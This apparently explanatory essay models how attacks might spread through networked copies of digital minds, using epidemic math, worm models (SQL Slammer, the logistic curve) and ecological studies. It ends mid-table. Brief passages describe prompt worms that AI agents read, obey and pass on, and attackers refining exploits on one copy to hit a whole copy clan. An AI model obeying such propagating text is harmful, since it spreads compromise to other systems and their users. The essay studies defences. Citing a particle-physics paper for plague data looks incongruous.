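# How fast attacks spread among networked copies of digital minds, and what could slow them

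## What it means for copies to have no spatial structure

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an advanced AI system or an emulated brain. Anyone who has its file can make exact copies, which isn't possible with a biological mind. A future population of digital minds could therefore consist largely of copies of a few originals, most of them running on servers connected by networks that carry a message around the world in a fraction of a second.

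Epidemiologists have long asked what slows the spread of disease among plants and animals. A disease of wild hosts has to cross fields, rivers and oceans, and the time this takes can spare the hosts on the far side. If a billion copies of one mind share a flaw and a network, they might have no such protection against an attack unless someone builds it in.

A billion is a large but plausible number. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projected that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts any AI system that shows enough of five outward traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether it feels anything. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about a narrower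 category, computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert put the probability that such systems are possible in principle at 90%. The choice of definition hardly affects how an attack spreads, since a host only has to run and communicate, but it greatly affects how bad the result would be.

A template is the stored model or mind from which copies are made. A copy is one running instance of a template, with its own memory and contacts. The number of copies need not match the number of machines. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations for a hundred different virtual friends, and Shiller would count each friend separately. A billion digital minds also need not all be copies of the same template.

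*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that moves from one system to another without the attacker having to break into each one separately. This definition includes the early email worms, which spread only as fast as people read their mail because someone had to open an attachment. The worms that matter most for copies are a narrower kind that spreads from each victim to the next without any human help.

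In a well-mixed population, any member is equally likely to meet any other. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, show that this assumption enters the standard equations through the rate of new infections, βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible members, I the number of infectious ones, N the total and β the rate of contacts that transmit. The term is correct only if an infectious member is equally likely to meet any susceptible member. Spatial structure means limits on who can meet whom that come from distance or from gaps between groups. Modellers represent it by splitting the population into patches, giving each patch its own outbreak, and adding a rate of movement between them. A set of local populations linked by occasional movement is called a metapopulation.

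A population can be well mixed at one scale and divided at a larger one. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) describes a small crustacean, *Daphnia dentifera*, that picks up a fungal parasite from lake water. Researchers found no spatial structure of infection within a lake, possibly because moving water disperses the spores. The parasite seems not to travel much between lakes, and the peak share of infected animals ranges from zero in some lakes to over 60% in others. A data centre full of copies might resemble one lake, while a worldwide network of copies could resemble one lake or thousands, depending on how people connect it.

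### One infected copy among 1,024

Suppose an attack has infected one of 1,024 copies, and every infected copy passes it to one other copy per step. If every contact reaches an uninfected copy, the number of infected copies doubles each step, from 1 to 2 to 4, and reaches 1,024 after ten steps. The doubling time, which is how long the number of infected copies takes to double early in an outbreak, is one step.

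A copy that picks its targets at random will sometimes pick one that the attack has already reached. Computer scientists study this process under the name of "push", a method of spreading a rumour or an update through a network. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, analyse the case in which anyone can call anyone. If a share *x* of the population is infected, the share one step later is close to 1 − (1 − *x*)e^(−*x*). While *x* is small this is almost exactly 2*x*. Applying the formula over and over to 1,024 copies gives these approximate numbers:

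| Step | If every contact finds a fresh victim | With random contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 215 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 566 |
| 12 | – | 899 |
| 14 | – | 1,004 |
| 16 | – | 1,021 |

Plotted against time, the right-hand column makes a stretched S. The number of copies reached nearly doubles at each of the first several steps, growth slows as victims run short, and the last few copies take a surprisingly long time to reach. The finish is slow because, as *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) notes, a member stays unreached when all the informed members fail to call it. Once nearly every copy is calling, an unreached copy has about a 37% (1/e) chance of escaping a given step, so each step reaches a bit under two thirds of those remaining. Daknama and colleagues put the average time to reach all *n* copies at log₂*n* + ln *n* + 1.18 steps, which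 is about 18 steps for 1,024 copies and about 52 for a billion.

The continuous version of this curve is the logistic curve, which Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived for computer worms. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already taken, and *K* the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Then

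d*a*/d*t* = *K a* (1 − *a*).

The factor *a* appears because more infected machines make more attempts. The factor (1 − *a*) is the share of attempts on vulnerable machines that reach an uninfected one. Early in the outbreak, (1 − *a*) is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is ln 2/*K*, or roughly 0.69/*K* hours.

Staniford and colleagues say that the speed depends only on *K*, not on the number of machines. This is true of the shape of the curve, though a larger population takes more doublings before half of it is infected. Starting from a single case, an attack reaches half of 1,024 copies in about ten doubling times and half of a billion in about thirty, so making the population a million times larger only triples the delay.

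### Why R0 is not a speed

In epidemiology, R0 (pronounced "R naught") is the average number of new infections that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak can be expected to continue if R0 is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) lists its three main components as the chance of infection per contact, the rate of contact, and how long a case stays contagious. R0 differs from place to place because people's contacts do. For measles alone, the paper cites a review with feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3.

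In the example of the 1,024 copies, no copy ever recovers. Each infected copy keeps making one contact per step for as long as the attack lasts, so R0 has no upper limit and the doubling time is more useful. Suppose instead that somebody cleans each infected copy after five steps on average and leaves it immune. R0 is then 5, and some copies are never infected, because the outbreak runs out of infectious copies before it runs out of susceptible ones. The final-size formula that Huang and Morris give implies that a little under 1% of copies would never be infected at an R0 of 5, and about 20% at an R0 of 2.

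R0 is a count of cases per case and has no unit of time in it. An R0 of 2 would fit a disease that takes a month to pass from one host to the next, and equally a worm that takes a second. The link between R0 and speed is the generation interval, which *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* defines as the time between the infection of one case and the infection of the case that transmitted to it. When every interval has the same length *T*, R0 = e^(*rT*), where *r* is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2/*r*. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, gives both formulas. Combined, they yield

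doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln R0.

An attack on software can spread much faster than measles without being more contagious, because the doubling time is proportional to *T* but depends on R0 only through its logarithm. Raising R0 from 2 to 200 shortens the doubling time less than eightfold, while cutting *T* from a week to a second shortens it about 600,000-fold.

### Shared flaw, contact and pace

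The spread of an attack among identical minds depends on three things that can vary separately. A shared flaw determines who can be infected, contact determines who can reach whom, and pace is how long each transmission takes. Discussions of identical minds tend to conflate the three.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that an attacker could probe some exact copies for psychological vulnerabilities, perfect an attack on them, and then apply it to the entire "copy clan". The attack exploits a flaw the copies share, so it doesn't require them to talk to each other. But if the copies sit on unconnected machines, the attacker still has to reach each one separately.

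Today's AI systems already share flaws on a large scale. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic designs for trading with language models (AI systems trained on text), found that 12 of 15 designs run on models from the GPT-4 family. According to the review, a single weakness can be exploited in every agent with the same underlying model. The review lists a shared environment as a separate hazard, because agents read what other agents write, such as market prices, and problems can therefore spread between agents that run on different models.

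Sameness can also make contact more dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that errors travel along the links between agents, and that agents built on one model are less able to correct them because they tend to share the same blind spots. Sameness also speeds up a worm that searches at random, since a random probe hits a target more often when the vulnerable software is more widespread. Staniford and colleagues count this as one of the ways to raise *K*. If only one copy in ten had the flaw, nine in ten random contacts would fail and early growth would be ten times slower. An attacker with a list of the vulnerable copies would be slowed much less.

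Spatial structure limits which hosts can reach each other and slows the spread of an infection between them. It does not affect which hosts have the flaw when the attack begins. Even a billion identical copies have a lot of spatial structure if their machines are disconnected from each other, and a thousand unrelated programs have very little if they all post to one message board.

Even without spatial structure, a population has some delay between its first infection and its last. In the random-contact example, the delay for a billion copies is about 52 steps, which is about a year if each step takes a week and under a minute if each step takes a second.

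Both figures assume that each infected copy makes one new contact per step and that the copies mix perfectly evenly. Being on the same network does not guarantee even mixing, because copies would have their own jobs and correspondents, and many might never exchange a message. The well-mixed case is better read as how an attack spreads when nothing about the network slows it.

### Worms and AI agents as evidence

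Digital minds are still "largely hypothetical", as Shiller puts it, so nobody has observed an attack spreading among them. The closest evidence comes from computer worms and from experiments on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and can exchange messages.

Computer security is relevant because digital minds would run on computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risks of emulated brains seem strongly connected to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Researchers have also measured how fast real worms spread on the open internet, where a machine can often send data to any address. One of these worms, SQL Slammer, comes close to a natural experiment in well-mixed spread.

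Attacks on digital minds differ from computer worms in ways that could make them spread either more slowly or faster. A worm exploits a flaw in a program, which runs the hostile code without evaluating it, and an attempt often takes only a few hundred bytes. An attack on a digital mind might need the victim to read something and think about it, or might have to replace a very large file, and either could take far longer. But copies of one template would be more uniform than internet machines, which have different owners, software and defences. The logistic model leaves out much of this. Staniford and colleagues say their model ignores patching during the outbreak, machines switched off at night, and spread behind firewalls.

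Today's AI agents, whether or not they are minds, are a closer comparison because they are copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that agents may often interact with others very similar to themselves, such as those based on the same chatbot. Experimenters have already spread prompt worms between agents. A prompt worm is malicious text or images that an agent reads, obeys and passes on. Agents with the same model can still respond differently because each has its own instructions and record of what it has seen, so a message that works on one may fail on the next. A digital mind with years of private memories might differ more from the original it was copied from than today's agents do. It might also notice that something was wrong and warn the others.

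The evidence is thinnest for emulated brains. No one knows whether a message could take over an emulated person the way a prompt can take over an agent. Bostrom and Shulman also consider electronic interventions that directly reprogram a digital mind's goals. Such an attack would work without persuasion, and how fast it spread would depend on the security of the underlying computer and how much data the attacker had to move.

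## How distance and gaps between hosts slow a disease

Before fast transport, most infections passed between hosts that lived close together. A large epidemic crossed the land as a front, with infection behind it and uninfected hosts ahead. The standard example is the Black Death, a plague that trading ships carried along the Mediterranean and that spread north through Europe from 1347. *The small-world effect is a modern phenomenon* (Marvel, Martin and colleagues, 2013) puts the speed of its front at about 800 kilometres a year. The plague reached France and Austria in 1348, Germany in 1349, and Scandinavia and Russia in 1350. If Europe's population had been well mixed, there would have been no front, because the first case would have been as likely to infect someone in Norway as someone next door.

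### Why local spread makes a moving front

In a local epidemic, cases multiply while people, fleas or spores carry the infection short distances in random directions. At growth rate *r*, one case becomes e^(*rt*) cases after time *t*. Random movement spreads a group that starts in one place into a bell curve, whose height at distance *x* from the starting point is proportional to e^(−*x*²/4*Dt*). The diffusion coefficient, *D*, measures how far infection moves in a given time, in units of area per unit of time. On a flat surface, the average squared distance from the starting point is 4*Dt*.

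Multiplying the two gives the approximate density of cases at distance *x*, which is proportional to e^(*rt* − *x*²/4*Dt*). Far from the start the negative term is larger and there are almost no cases. Close to the start the positive term is larger and cases are everywhere. The front lies where the two terms balance:

*rt* = *x*²/4*Dt*, so *x* = 2√(*rD*) × *t*.

The front therefore moves at a constant speed, *c* = 2√(*rD*). Wandering alone would move the edge outward a distance proportional to √*t*, so it would keep slowing down. Growth keeps the speed up because the few cases that get ahead multiply where they land. The calculation leaves out the loss of susceptible hosts, but this doesn't change the speed, because hosts run out behind the front and the speed depends on the few cases at its leading edge.

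*Spatial Networks* (2010), a review of networks laid out in space, gets the same result by looking for a wave that keeps its shape as it moves. A wave slower than 2√(*rD*) is impossible because it would need a negative number of cases at its leading edge. From most starting conditions, the epidemic settles at this minimum speed.

The speed of a disease's front rises with the square root of its growth rate, *r*, so faster growth helps a disease less on a landscape than in a well-mixed population. Quadrupling *r* cuts the time to reach everyone to a quarter if the population is well mixed, but only to a half if a front has to cross the country. In *Acceleration of plague outbreaks in the second pandemic*, Earn, Ma and colleagues (2020) used wills, parish registers and weekly lists of deaths to estimate that plague in London grew 3.9 times as fast in the 16th and 17th centuries as in the 14th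 (95% interval 1.5 to 10.3). If plague still moved between places as it had before, its front would have travelled about twice as fast.

### The formula and the Black Death

The physicist J. V. Noble applied this kind of equation to the Black Death in 1974, and *Spatial Networks* works through his numbers. Spreading 85 million people evenly over Europe gives about 20 per square kilometre. Noble estimated that at this density one infected person would infect others at a rate of 20 a year, and that infected people died or recovered at a rate of 15 a year, so the average illness lasted a little over three weeks. The difference between the two rates is *r* = 5 per year, so cases double about every 50 days, and R0 is only 1.33.

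Noble had no measurements of *D*. He assumed that plague moved like news, and that news wandered about 100 miles in a year. Squaring this gives 10,000 square miles a year, or about 26,000 km², and the formula then gives a front speed of about 700 kilometres a year. The review sets this against historical estimates of 300 to 600. (It prints *D* as 10,000 km² a year, which would give only about 450 kilometres a year, so the units seem to have slipped.)

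*Gauged SU(4) Strain Symmetry and the Non Abelian Field Theory* (2026), a speculative physics paper, takes its front speed of 2 to 3 kilometres a day from the historian Ole Benedictow and uses a doubling time of 23 to 35 days. It then solves the formula for *D* and gets 40 to 90 km² a day. Noble's guess about gossip works out at 71, which is within that range. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper's *D* was calculated to fit the formula, not measured independently, and its front speed is well above the range that Noble's result was meant to match.

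*A comprehensive spatial-temporal infection model* (2020) calculates that the Black Death spread at 2.7 miles a day, while the observed speed was about 1 mile a day. The calculation assumes the disease was pneumonic plague, which passes directly from person to person, but Earn and colleagues think 14th-century plague grew too slowly to have spread that way. The model is more accurate for the 2009 influenza pandemic in the United States, predicting 29 miles a day against about 23 observed. Its diffusion coefficient, *D*, for influenza is roughly 90 times Noble's for plague, and that difference alone makes the disease front move nine or ten times faster.

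So the formula is accurate to within a factor of two or three, provided somebody can estimate *D*. It explains why a disease that doubled every month or two still took several years to cross Europe.

### Counting steps on a grid

Imagine a million hosts arranged in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with one host in each cell. If infection spreads one cell up, down, left or right in each step, it takes about 500 steps to get from the centre to the nearest edge and about 1,000 to reach the corners. The table compares this with a well-mixed population, first where every contact reaches an uninfected host and then where contacts are random, using the average that Daknama and colleagues derived.

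| Hosts | Grid, to nearest edge | Grid, to corners | Well mixed, perfect doubling | Well mixed, random contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 1,000 | 20 | 35 |
| 1 billion | 15,800 | 31,600 | 30 | 52 |

Making the population a thousand times larger multiplies the time on the grid by about 32. In the well-mixed population it adds ten doublings.

The infection spreads slowly on the grid because only cells at the edge of the infected area have uninfected neighbors. After *t* steps, it has reached 2*t*² + 2*t* + 1 cells, which is 841 after 20 steps. If the number of infected cells had doubled at every step, it would have reached about a million.

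If each step takes a week, infection needs about 600 years to reach every corner of the billion-host grid, compared with about a year in the well-mixed population. If each step takes a second, as in an attack that moves at the speed of software, infection covers the grid in less than nine hours, so local contact alone would give defenders about a working day to respond.

Limiting contact to neighbours can also stop an outbreak altogether. Suppose that an infected cell has one chance to infect each of its four neighbours and then recovers with permanent immunity. According to *Spatial Networks*, an infection on a square grid can spread indefinitely only if the chance of passing it to each neighbour is above 50%. At 45%, the first case infects 1.8 others on average, but the outbreak still dies out because the new cases are close together and have neighbours in common. In a well-mixed population,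 an outbreak with an R0 of 1.8 would infect about 73% of members if it survived its first few cases.

### Outbreaks that cannot leave their group

In a metapopulation, such as a set of towns, herds or ponds, an outbreak can grow inside a group only if R0 is above 1. To keep spreading, it also has to reach new groups before it burns out in the old ones, which requires R*, the average number of new groups infected by one infected group, to be above 1.

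*Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2008) derives R* as a product. In the simplest case, every group has *N* members, and each member has a probability *p* of leaving on any given day. A local outbreak infects a share *α* of the group, and each case stays infectious for 1/*μ* days. The group therefore sends out about *pαN*/*μ* infected travellers over the whole outbreak.

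Most of these travellers may achieve nothing. Even when R0 is above 1, the chain of infections that starts from a single case dies out by luck with probability 1/R0. The chance that a traveller starts a new outbreak is then 1 − 1/R0, which is close to R0 − 1 when R0 is only slightly above 1. Multiplying the two factors gives

R* ≈ (*pαN*/*μ*) × (R0 − 1).

A small correction, (*k* − 1)/*k*, is needed because one of a group's *k* neighbours gave it the infection.

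Colizza and Vespignani's longer paper, *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (2007), gives figures for a mild influenza with an R0 of 1.1 and an infectious period of three days. It infects about 17% of a group. If 20 people leave the group each day, about ten infected people leave during the outbreak, and each has roughly a one in ten chance of starting an outbreak elsewhere. Each infected group therefore infects about one other, which means R* is about 1. With fewer than 20 travellers a day, the disease may reach a few neighbouring groups but fails to spread through the metapopulation, even though its R0 is above 1.

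The slowing effect of limited travel weakens quickly as a disease becomes more contagious. At an R0 of 2, with the same three-day infection, less than one traveller a day would be enough to spread the disease between populations, because the local outbreak is larger and each infected traveller is more likely to start a new one.

Hubs further weaken the protection that gaps between groups provide. A group with many links is more likely to catch the infection and then passes it to more neighbours, so R* rises as links become more unevenly distributed, even if the average number per group stays the same. On the worldwide airline network, the 2007 paper puts the threshold for the same mild influenza at about 0.003 travellers a day, or roughly one a year. The quietest real connections carry about three times as many, so halving air travel would do little to contain a pandemic. The paper cites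 studies in which restrictions had to stop more than 90% of travel before they slowed global spread considerably.

The derivation also assumes that local outbreaks end. If the infection persists in a group, the group keeps sending out infected travellers, and according to the 2007 paper, the disease will eventually reach other groups however rare travel is. An attack on copies that nobody cleans or shuts down would persist in the same way. Limiting groups of copies to exchanging one message a month would delay the attack's spread between them, but it would not hold R* below 1.

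### Rare long jumps

A disease advances as a clear front only when long journeys are rare. Marvel and colleagues simulated two outbreaks on a grid of a million sites, each starting from one carrier in the centre, with the same population density and the same average chance of transmission. In the first, the chance of contact fell exponentially with distance, and the infection spread as a neat disc. In the second, it fell more slowly, as a power law, and separate outbreaks appeared far from the centre until no clear front remained.

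An article in Infection Control Today on work by the physicist Oskar Hallatschek illustrates these two kinds of decline. Under an exponential decline, the chance of a trip might halve with every additional 10 miles. Under a power law, it might halve each time the distance doubles. A trip of 1,000 miles is then a hundred times rarer than a trip of 10 miles under the power law, and about 10³⁰ times rarer under the exponential, so in practice nobody makes it.

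Marvel and colleagues also prove that, in their equations, a front can advance at a steady speed only if contact falls off exponentially or faster with distance. They infer that long-distance contacts were exponentially rare in 14th-century Europe. This inference is probably too strong, because their equations treat infection as a continuous quantity, so a minute fraction of a case can arrive a thousand miles away and start to grow. In reality, at least one infected traveller has to make the journey, and Hallatschek found that even a power-law falloff can produce a slow wave if long jumps are rare enough. The Black Death's steady front is therefore good evidence that long journeys were rare, but weaker evidence of how rare they were.

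Each successful jump starts a new outbreak with its own front. The new outbreak can then launch more long jumps, as Physics World explains in its account of Hallatschek's work. Wind can carry the spores of rust fungi, which attack wheat and other crops, far beyond the next field. Livestock diseases can also jump, and *Spatial Networks* describes the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain as local spread with rare long-distance jumps.

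Papaïx, Burdon and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Pathogen Specialisation in a Host Metapopulation*, simulated a rust-like disease in 50 plant populations. When seeds and spores travelled only short distances, the populations grew and shrank at different times. When both travelled far, all 50 grew and shrank together, as if there were no gaps between them. Limiting how far the seeds travelled could also preserve a wide variety of pathogens.

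A few long links can undo the protection of local contact. *Spatial Networks* reproduces two simulations of an outbreak on a grid. On a plain grid, the outbreak left large areas untouched. With shortcuts between random pairs of sites, at a density of 1%, no large untouched areas remained. Shortcuts also let an outbreak keep going at a lower chance of transmission. A network of copies could therefore behave much like a well-mixed one even if almost all its links were local.

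### Air travel and effective distance

Air travel creates many long-distance links. In 2003 the respiratory disease SARS spread from China to nearby countries and also to Europe and North America, so distance on a map poorly predicted where it would appear next.

In 2013, Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing proposed a different measure, called effective distance. If a share *P* of the travellers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance from the first to the second is 1 − ln *P*. A destination that receives half of the travellers is at a distance of 1.7, and one that receives a thousandth of them is at 7.9. For journeys with several legs, the effective distance is the smallest total over all possible routes. The logarithm turns the multiplication of probabilities along a route into addition, and the 1 adds a fixed amount for each leg. By this measure, two large airports on different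 continents can be closer than two small towns in the same valley.

*Saving Human Lives* (2014) calculates the effective distance from Zurich to the world's airports. An epidemic that looks scattered on an ordinary map becomes a regular wave when the airports are arranged by effective distance. The disease then reaches each airport after a time approximately equal to the airport's effective distance divided by the wave's speed. Effective distance depends only on the network, so health officials could work out the likely order of arrival before they knew much about the disease.

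Brockmann and Helbing reported that arrival times in the SARS outbreak and the 2009 influenza pandemic rose roughly in line with effective distance. Other tests have relied on simulated epidemics. *Global disease spread* (2008) had already built a similar measure from passenger flows and city populations, and it predicted very accurately the order in which a disease would reach cities. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) extended Brockmann and Helbing's measure from the most probable route to every possible route, and found a strong correlation with simulated arrival times on the network of US airports. Simulations are an easier test than real outbreaks because simulated travellers follow exactly the traffic data used to calculate the distance, while real travellers change their plans when they hear of an outbreak.

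The definition doesn't use physical distance, and the 2016 paper notes that its version works on any network whose links have a direction and a weight. For copies that exchange messages, *P* could be the share of a copy's messages that go to a particular partner. Distance would then depend on message traffic rather than location, so two copies on opposite sides of the world would be neighbours if they worked together all day.

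### Clustered hosts

Gaps between hosts can also help a disease at the start, because hosts that live apart from some neighbours often live close to others. North and Godfray (2017), in *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation*, modelled a landscape of sites that are empty, occupied by healthy hosts or occupied by infected ones. Hosts colonise empty sites and local populations die out, and the resulting pattern of occupied sites depends on how far the hosts move. If they move only short distances, the occupied sites form clusters.

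A disease establishes itself more easily when its hosts are clustered, especially if it spreads on its own over short distances, as spores do. The first infected site probably has several occupied sites nearby, and short-range spores land among them. Spores that travel far lose this advantage because many land on empty ground.

The same clustering then makes it harder for the disease to persist. Once the nearby sites are infected, most spores land where the disease is already present, and healthy populations survive mainly where spores rarely arrive. The disease spreads more slowly than in an equivalent model without spatial structure, and it may infect fewer sites in the long run. Both effects are weaker for a disease that travels inside its hosts, because infected hosts can also carry it to empty sites they colonise. If the habitat is patchy, such a disease can become more common than it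 would be without spatial structure.

Earlier models of plant disease found that a medium range suits a pathogen best, because it has to exploit local hosts and also spread beyond them. North and Godfray attribute part of their disagreement with these models to where the first infection lands. Their spore-borne disease always begins in an occupied site, which probably has occupied neighbours, and this favours short range from the start.

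North and Godfray's results also show that R* is a limited predictor of how a disease spreads in a clustered population. They calculate it for the first infected site, while the neighbouring sites are still healthy, so a disease can have an R* above 1 at that moment, then run out of hosts in its own cluster and fail to spread further. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a disease with an R* below 1 will not persist. Such a disease did persist in a very few of their simulations, possibly because the runs were too short or because their formula for R* is only approximate.

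## When separation preserves diversity and when it leaves hosts vulnerable

Separation between populations can slow a disease and also keep different kinds of host and pathogen alive. In a well-mixed population, a strain that loses to its competitors loses everywhere at about the same time, but in a divided one it may die out in one place while it does well in another, and its descendants can later resettle the first. This works only while the strain declines at different times in different places, because a bad season that hits all of them at once leaves no survivors to return.

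A mildew that infects ribwort plantain, a common meadow plant, persists in this way in the Åland Islands of Finland. *Spatially structured eco-evolutionary dynamics in a host-pathogen interaction* (Höckerstedt, Numminen and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 20% and 90% of its local populations die out each winter. Wind-borne spores from the survivors start new infections the next summer. According to Penczykowski and colleagues, the mildew stays in most meadows for only a year or two at a time. They also report that over 13 years, winters grew milder and outbreaks in different meadows became more synchronised, probably because the mildew's chances of surviving the winter became more similar from place to place.

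### Competing bacteria on plates and in flasks

In 2002, biologists tested the effect of mixing on three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that compete as in rock–paper–scissors. One strain produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance alters proteins that the cell also uses to take up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producer's growth.

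The biologists grew the strains together on plates of gel. Every 24 hours they pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample of the bacteria in their existing pattern. All three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks of liquid, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. On another set of plates, the biologists scrambled the pattern by pressing each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles. The outcome was almost the same as in the flasks, so the mixing, not the liquid, caused the other two strains to decline.

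On the undisturbed plates, the strains formed patches, and a patch that advanced into one neighbour soon lost ground to another. In the mixed populations, the producer met sensitive cells everywhere and wiped them out. With no sensitive cells left to outgrow it, the resistant strain then displaced the producer. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, adds that a producer on a surface gets the space its toxin clears, but in a mixed liquid it shares that space with every other strain.

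The experiment ended after a week because new resistant mutants had appeared among the sensitive cells, so it doesn't show how long the three strains could have lived together. In a matching simulation with local contact, they coexisted for at least 10,000 turnovers of the population under a wide range of settings, but not all. Even without mixing, the community can collapse if producing or resisting the toxin burdens the cells too much or too little.

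In the rust simulation by Papaïx and colleagues, short-range movement had a similar effect. The landscape contained two types of plant, and the pathogen began as a single generalist that could infect both. Mutants could become better at infecting one type but worse at infecting the other. When seeds travelled only short distances and spores travelled short or moderate ones, up to four groups of pathogen strains coexisted, two fully specialised on one plant type and two partly specialised. Four groups coexisted only if specialists gained more on one plant type than they lost on the other, and at most three survived when gain and loss were equal.

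When long-distance movement synchronized the populations and specialists gained more than they lost, one plant type could die out everywhere, and the only pathogen left was the specialist on the other type. In this model, short-distance movement preserved variety among pathogens, which does not help the plants.

### Why local contact can favour milder pathogens

Local contact can also affect how harmful a pathogen becomes. Biologists call this harm virulence. Many models assume that a strain that exploits its host harder transmits faster but also kills the host sooner, and natural selection then settles on a compromise. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, show how the compromise shifts when infection passes only between neighbours. In their model with host deaths, a new strain grows at the rate

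λ = *βq* − (*d* + *α*),

where *β* is its transmission rate, *q* the share of neighbouring sites that hold susceptible hosts, *d* the hosts' natural death rate and *α* the extra death rate from the disease.

A more aggressive strain has a higher *β*, but it also uses up nearby susceptible hosts sooner, which lowers its own *q*. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and tests, calls this "self-shading", because most infected hosts end up surrounded by other infected hosts. A milder strain keeps more susceptible hosts within reach. In a well-mixed population, *q* is the same for every strain, so using up hosts puts an aggressive strain at no particular disadvantage. When Boots and Akira Sasaki modelled a mixture of local and long-distance infection in 1999, virulence rose steadily as the long-distance share grew.

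Lion and Boots found that whether local contact favours milder strains depends on what happens to hosts after infection. If hosts recover and can immediately catch the disease again, local contact makes no difference to virulence. Local contact favours milder strains if infected hosts die and leave gaps, or if they recover with long-lasting immunity. Even where deaths leave gaps, a moderate share of long-distance infections can favour strains more harmful than those in a well-mixed population. A network of mostly local links with some long ones could therefore produce the most harmful pathogens.

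Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 by letting viruses evolve in many small populations of bacteria. A later experiment, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, used the virus T4 and *E. coli* and found that restricting movement between populations favoured viruses with low infectivity and low virulence. Unrestricted movement favoured viruses that entered and left cells quickly, even though they killed the bacteria so fast that they produced fewer offspring overall. *Social Bacteriophages*, a review, explains that aggressive viruses beat milder ones within a population, but a population of mild viruses lasts longer and eventually outproduces a population of aggressive ones. Restricted movement favours mild viruses by keeping aggressive ones away from them.

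Bashey (2007) points out that the pathogens in Kerr's experiment, and in a similar one by Boots and Mealor, became milder only in that they evolved to infect fewer hosts, not to harm each host less. Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues even found that low migration increased virulence.

Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, also found faster killing. They started with virus strains that killed bacteria in about 29 or 37 minutes, and let them compete for about 20 generations in 24 sets of 12 small populations. When bacteria were scarce, as they tend to be when viruses spread locally, selection favoured viruses that killed in about 28 minutes. When bacteria were more plentiful and each population began with a single strain, the killing time was about 31 minutes. The fast killers transmitted less, so in one sense they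 used their hosts sparingly. But the researchers had chosen strains in which low transmission always came with fast killing, so the experiment shows only that this outcome is possible.

These results all concern pathogens that vary and compete over many generations. A software attack that copies itself exactly produces no milder variants for selection to favor. Even an attack that did vary might end before milder variants gained an advantage. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an experiment with a bacterial virus in well-mixed populations, where the more virulent strain did best early in the epidemic, while uninfected hosts were plentiful.

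### Isolated and connected plantains in Åland

The plantains of Åland are strong evidence that separation does not generally protect hosts, though the results so far might suggest that it does. About 4,000 populations grow in an area of 50 by 70 kilometres. *Coinfection with a virus constrains within‐host infection load* describes them as patches averaging half a hectare, with rock, forest, water or farmland in between. Every September since 2001, about 40 field assistants have recorded which patches have mildew. From 2001 to 2008 they also estimated the area the plants covered.

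Höckerstedt and colleagues measured how well connected each population *i* is with the formula

*S*ᵢ = Σ e^(−*d*ᵢⱼ/2) √*A*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all other populations *j*, *A*ⱼ is the area of plantain in population *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is its distance in kilometres. The 2 is the average distance of dispersal, also in kilometres. A population 2 kilometres away counts 37% as much as an equally large one next door, and a population 10 kilometres away counts less than 1%.

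They then used 24,042 field observations to compare how populations grew after years with and without mildew, allowing for rainfall and drought. Overall, populations grew more slowly after a year with mildew. The estimated reduction in growth was largest in the most isolated fifth of populations and smallest in the best-connected fifth. These estimates are uncertain because mildew infects only 2% to 16% of populations in a year. Isolated populations also grew more slowly without mildew, which could be a sign of inbreeding.

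To test whether the isolated plants were less resistant, Höckerstedt and colleagues collected seeds from 20 populations, half of them isolated and half well connected. In each half, five populations had been infected in several years between 2001 and 2014 and five had stayed healthy. Seeds from one isolated, healthy population germinated poorly, which left 19. The researchers grew ten plants from each population and brushed spores of four mildew strains, all from other populations, onto detached leaves. They tested each plant twice against each strain, for a total of 1,520 inoculations. After 12 days they examined the leaves under a microscope and counted a plant as resistant to a strain only if both leaves were clean.

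A plant can resist any combination of the four strains, from none to all, which gives 16 possible resistance profiles. All 16 occurred among the 190 plants, but some were more common than others. The estimates in the table are calculated from the coefficients that Höckerstedt and colleagues report. The middle column converts their diversity index into the number of equally common profiles that would give the same value.

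| Plantain populations | Variety of resistance profiles | Chance that a typical plant resists the first mildew strain |
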